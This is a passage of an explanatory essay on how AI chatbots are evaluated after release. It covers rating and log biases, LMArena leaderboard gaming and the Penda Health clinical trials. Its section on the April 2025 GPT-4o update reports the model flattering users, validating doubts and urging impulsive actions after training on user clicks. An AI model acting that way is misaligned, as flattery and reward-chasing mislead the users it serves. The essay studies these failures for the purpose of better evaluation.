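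Hullman adds that studies often find little benefit from explanations without showing whether the explanation failed or the task left no room for improvement. She recommends calculating beforehand how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation. If the discharge chatbot were right 99% of the time and patients already followed all its advice, a perfect explanation could raise their accuracy by only one percentage point. An experiment with 600 people would probably not detect so small a gain. If a software fault causes the remaining errors, an explanation that helps an engineer find it could protect more patients than one meant to help each patient catch the error.

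## Evidence from deployed systems: votes, ratings and live tests

Once a chatbot has users, its developer can learn from them without recruiting participants. The discharge chatbot's developer could put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or read a sample of the conversations. She could also run an A/B test, in which software randomly gives some patients a new version and the rest the old one, and compare the two groups. Staff could try the new version before release, and the developer could enter it in a public contest where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

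Such data can cover a great many patients with real letters and real tablets. By the formula used earlier for the discharge study, an A/B test with 100,000 patients in each group could detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points in how many take the right dose. But the chatbot doesn't record what patients take, so a company can easily compare only the clicks, messages and visits it does record.

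Live data also reflects the finished product, which for most people is an app that adds hidden instructions, filters and web search to the model. Researchers usually run static benchmarks through an API, a connection that lets a program send questions directly to a model. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions about safety and social bias to the same ChatGPT model through the API and through the app. Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points, but turning on web search lowered it by up to 8 points. The model also often refused a question in one setting and answered it in another.

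### What clicks and logs leave out

Few people click on rating buttons, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 patients are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 5% of the 1,000 dissatisfied patients click thumbs-down. The developer sees 90 positive and 50 negative ratings, or 64% approval, although 90% of patients are satisfied. Ratings can also overstate quality, because a patient who got a wrong dose in a friendly tone may see no reason to complain.

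People who stop using a chatbot also stop rating it. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 of the other 300 leave, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 70% to 87.5%, even though the chatbot hasn't improved. An A/B test can avoid this bias if the developer counts everyone assigned to each version, including those who left.

Conversation logs show what people ask, which can surprise developers. In 2025, OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than a year earlier. But logs don't record what people do after the chat ends. If a patient then takes one tablet instead of two and returns to hospital ten days later, his conversation may look the same as a successful one.

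Ratings and logs usually cannot show what caused a change, because the users or their questions may have changed at the same time. An A/B test can show the cause because it assigns users to versions at random, but it measures the new version's effect only on what the company tracks and only while the test lasts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into these limits when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version, which reached all users by 25 April 2025, was noticeably sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

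OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release.

| Source of evidence | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff ("vibe checks") | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, or worried about its tone and style |
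| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Monitoring for two days after full release | The behaviour clearly did not meet expectations |

The testers had vague misgivings about the update, but the company released it because the test results were favourable and users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

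OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards it already used in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, the main reward might score an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the click-based reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the click-based reward has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, but at 40% the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

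This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the click-based reward.

The episode is evidence against relying on either automated tests or users' approval. The automated tests missed the flattery because none of them measured it, though a model judge instructed to look for it might have found it. Users' approval was misleading, since it helped to cause the flattery and then counted in favour of releasing the model. This fits the experiments in which people gave flattering chatbots higher ratings.

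The expert testers came closest, but one success doesn't show how reliable they are. If testers feel that something is "slightly off" in every other update, a company can't block a release each time. To judge their reliability, an outsider would need a record of the testers' earlier misgivings and how each one turned out.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but someone who never learns that the model's advice was bad can stay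 satisfied for years.

### Informal testing by users

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, 82% of whom said they had done a "vibe check", judging a model by trying it on their own questions or tasks. Most used tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. When they judged answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the answer fitted their way of working. Of the volunteers, 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

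The researchers recruited the volunteers on social media, and nearly all were AI specialists or other technical people, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary users. They also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They concluded that people personalise both the questions they ask and the standards by which they judge the answers.

To imitate this, Itzhak and colleagues had language models rewrite programming problems for four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. Model judges then compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. The judges playing the beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons with the original problems and 94% with the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded but not personalised, the figure was 8%, so the personal details seem to have caused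 the change.

This shows that the choice of questions can reverse a comparison, but not that real beginners would prefer GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 helped rewrite the problems and was one of the judges, so the comparison may be biased in its favor. The researchers present the procedure as a proof of concept, and the next step would be to have beginners choose between the same answers.

### Public votes and how companies can game them

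LMArena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects a very large number of informal judgements. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties. The voters resemble users more than paid raters do, because they ask their own questions, but they vote before they could find out whether the advice works.

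*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that companies could test several unnamed versions of a model, then publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Picking the highest of many scores tends to overstate quality, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each receives about 1,000 votes. Each score then has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 will on average be about 22 points too high.

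The researchers submitted one model twice under different names, without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the margins of error overlap, so the scores do not really differ. But a company allowed to publish the higher score still gains four places by chance.

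The two sides also disagree about how much companies gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is far more than chance produces, so most of the gain would come from versions that voters really prefer.

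New votes also reduce the part of the advantage that is due to chance. If LMArena combined 1,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, the 22-point advantage in the example would shrink to about 7. Its September 2025 policy still allows companies to test several versions privately, but LMArena now marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring the main problem, that companies can pick their best result and keep the others secret. The new policy makes the published score more accurate but still lets companies keep their other results secret.

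A company can train its model to please LMArena's voters, and collecting more votes does not correct for this. LMArena shares conversations from private tests with the companies that run them, so companies that test more get more data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in the training examples from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks.

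LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a model to judge answers to 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't show that people would vote for the retrained model. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on data that resembles the test.

One of the disputes is mostly about definitions. LMArena says open models accounted for 40.9% of the activity on its site and accuses the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7% for models whose weights (the numbers a model has learned) are public but whose training materials are not. The two categories total 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

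### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

A company that controls who gets a new tool can learn far more from its release than from votes or clicks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, an assistant introduced by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The assistant uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician makes every decision. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

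From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (the paper's abstract gives 39,849). Physicians who did not know about the tool looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 of these visits, as did two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult after a month of getting used to it.

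| Type of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

According to the paper's figures, physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

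The physicians often disagreed with each other, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. For errors in the history, agreement between the models and the physicians was slightly higher. Yet the models' ratings mostly showed larger benefits than the physicians' did. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and the two judges all come from OpenAI and may have similar standards for good notes. A developer who used only model judges would have reported a treatment benefit at least 50% larger than the physicians found.

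The raters saw only the visit notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care. This is less of a concern for prescriptions, because the notes record which medicines the clinician ordered.

The live test also exposed problems that earlier testing had missed. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and saw that warnings often arrived too late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. At first, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved about as often as the control group would have. Penda then made the system faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The benefit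 therefore depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool, which a test of GPT-4o alone could not have shown.

The effect on patients' recovery was less clear. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients did not answer these questions.

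In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patients' health at Penda in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients and lost touch with only 90. An expert panel again preferred the notes written with AI, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

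After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without; at another, the numbers were 90 and 585. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, without mentioning that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

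The trial was too small to settle the question because failures were rare. By the usual formula, it could reliably detect a fall in the failure rate only if the rate dropped from 2% to about 1.2% or lower. If patients of the same clinician had similar results, the fall would have to be even larger. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A trial of that size could detect a fall from 2% to roughly 1.8%.

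Together, the studies also show that an expert's rating can differ greatly from a patient's result. In the first, physicians found treatment errors in over half of the control group's visits, while in the second, treatment failed for about one patient in 50. The patients and definitions differed, but most of what the physicians counted as errors evidently did not lead to treatment failure within two weeks. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, is a mistake but may cause no visible harm in that time.

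### Tests that companies do not publish

Companies keep details of A/B tests private, as they do with formal user studies. OpenAI describes an A/B test as a normal step before it updates ChatGPT, and by May 2025 it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Its long account of the failed update omits how many people took part in the test, how long it lasted and how strongly they preferred the new version. Most results from Meta's private tests on LMArena are also unpublished. If each of the 27 versions received 1,000 votes, the minimum in LMArena's later policy, people cast 27,000 votes in those tests.

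The A/B tests that OpenAI describes measure ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. They don't show whether people understood the advice or acted on it correctly, which academic researchers also neglect to study. Companies may run other studies that do show this, but the A/B tests aren't evidence that they do.

System cards, the documents in which companies describe a major model's safety tests, are an obvious place to report such studies. But nobody seems to have counted how many 2026 cards include a test in which ordinary users carried out a task.

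Companies can also choose which results to release. OpenAI paid for the first Penda study and helped to analyse it, and the main result was favourable. Readers can't know whether OpenAI would have publicised a failure as widely, though that doesn't make the result wrong. The later trial was entered in a public registry, which makes it harder to leave an unwelcome result unpublished. A company could do the same for an A/B test by announcing what it will measure and then publishing the result, whatever it is.
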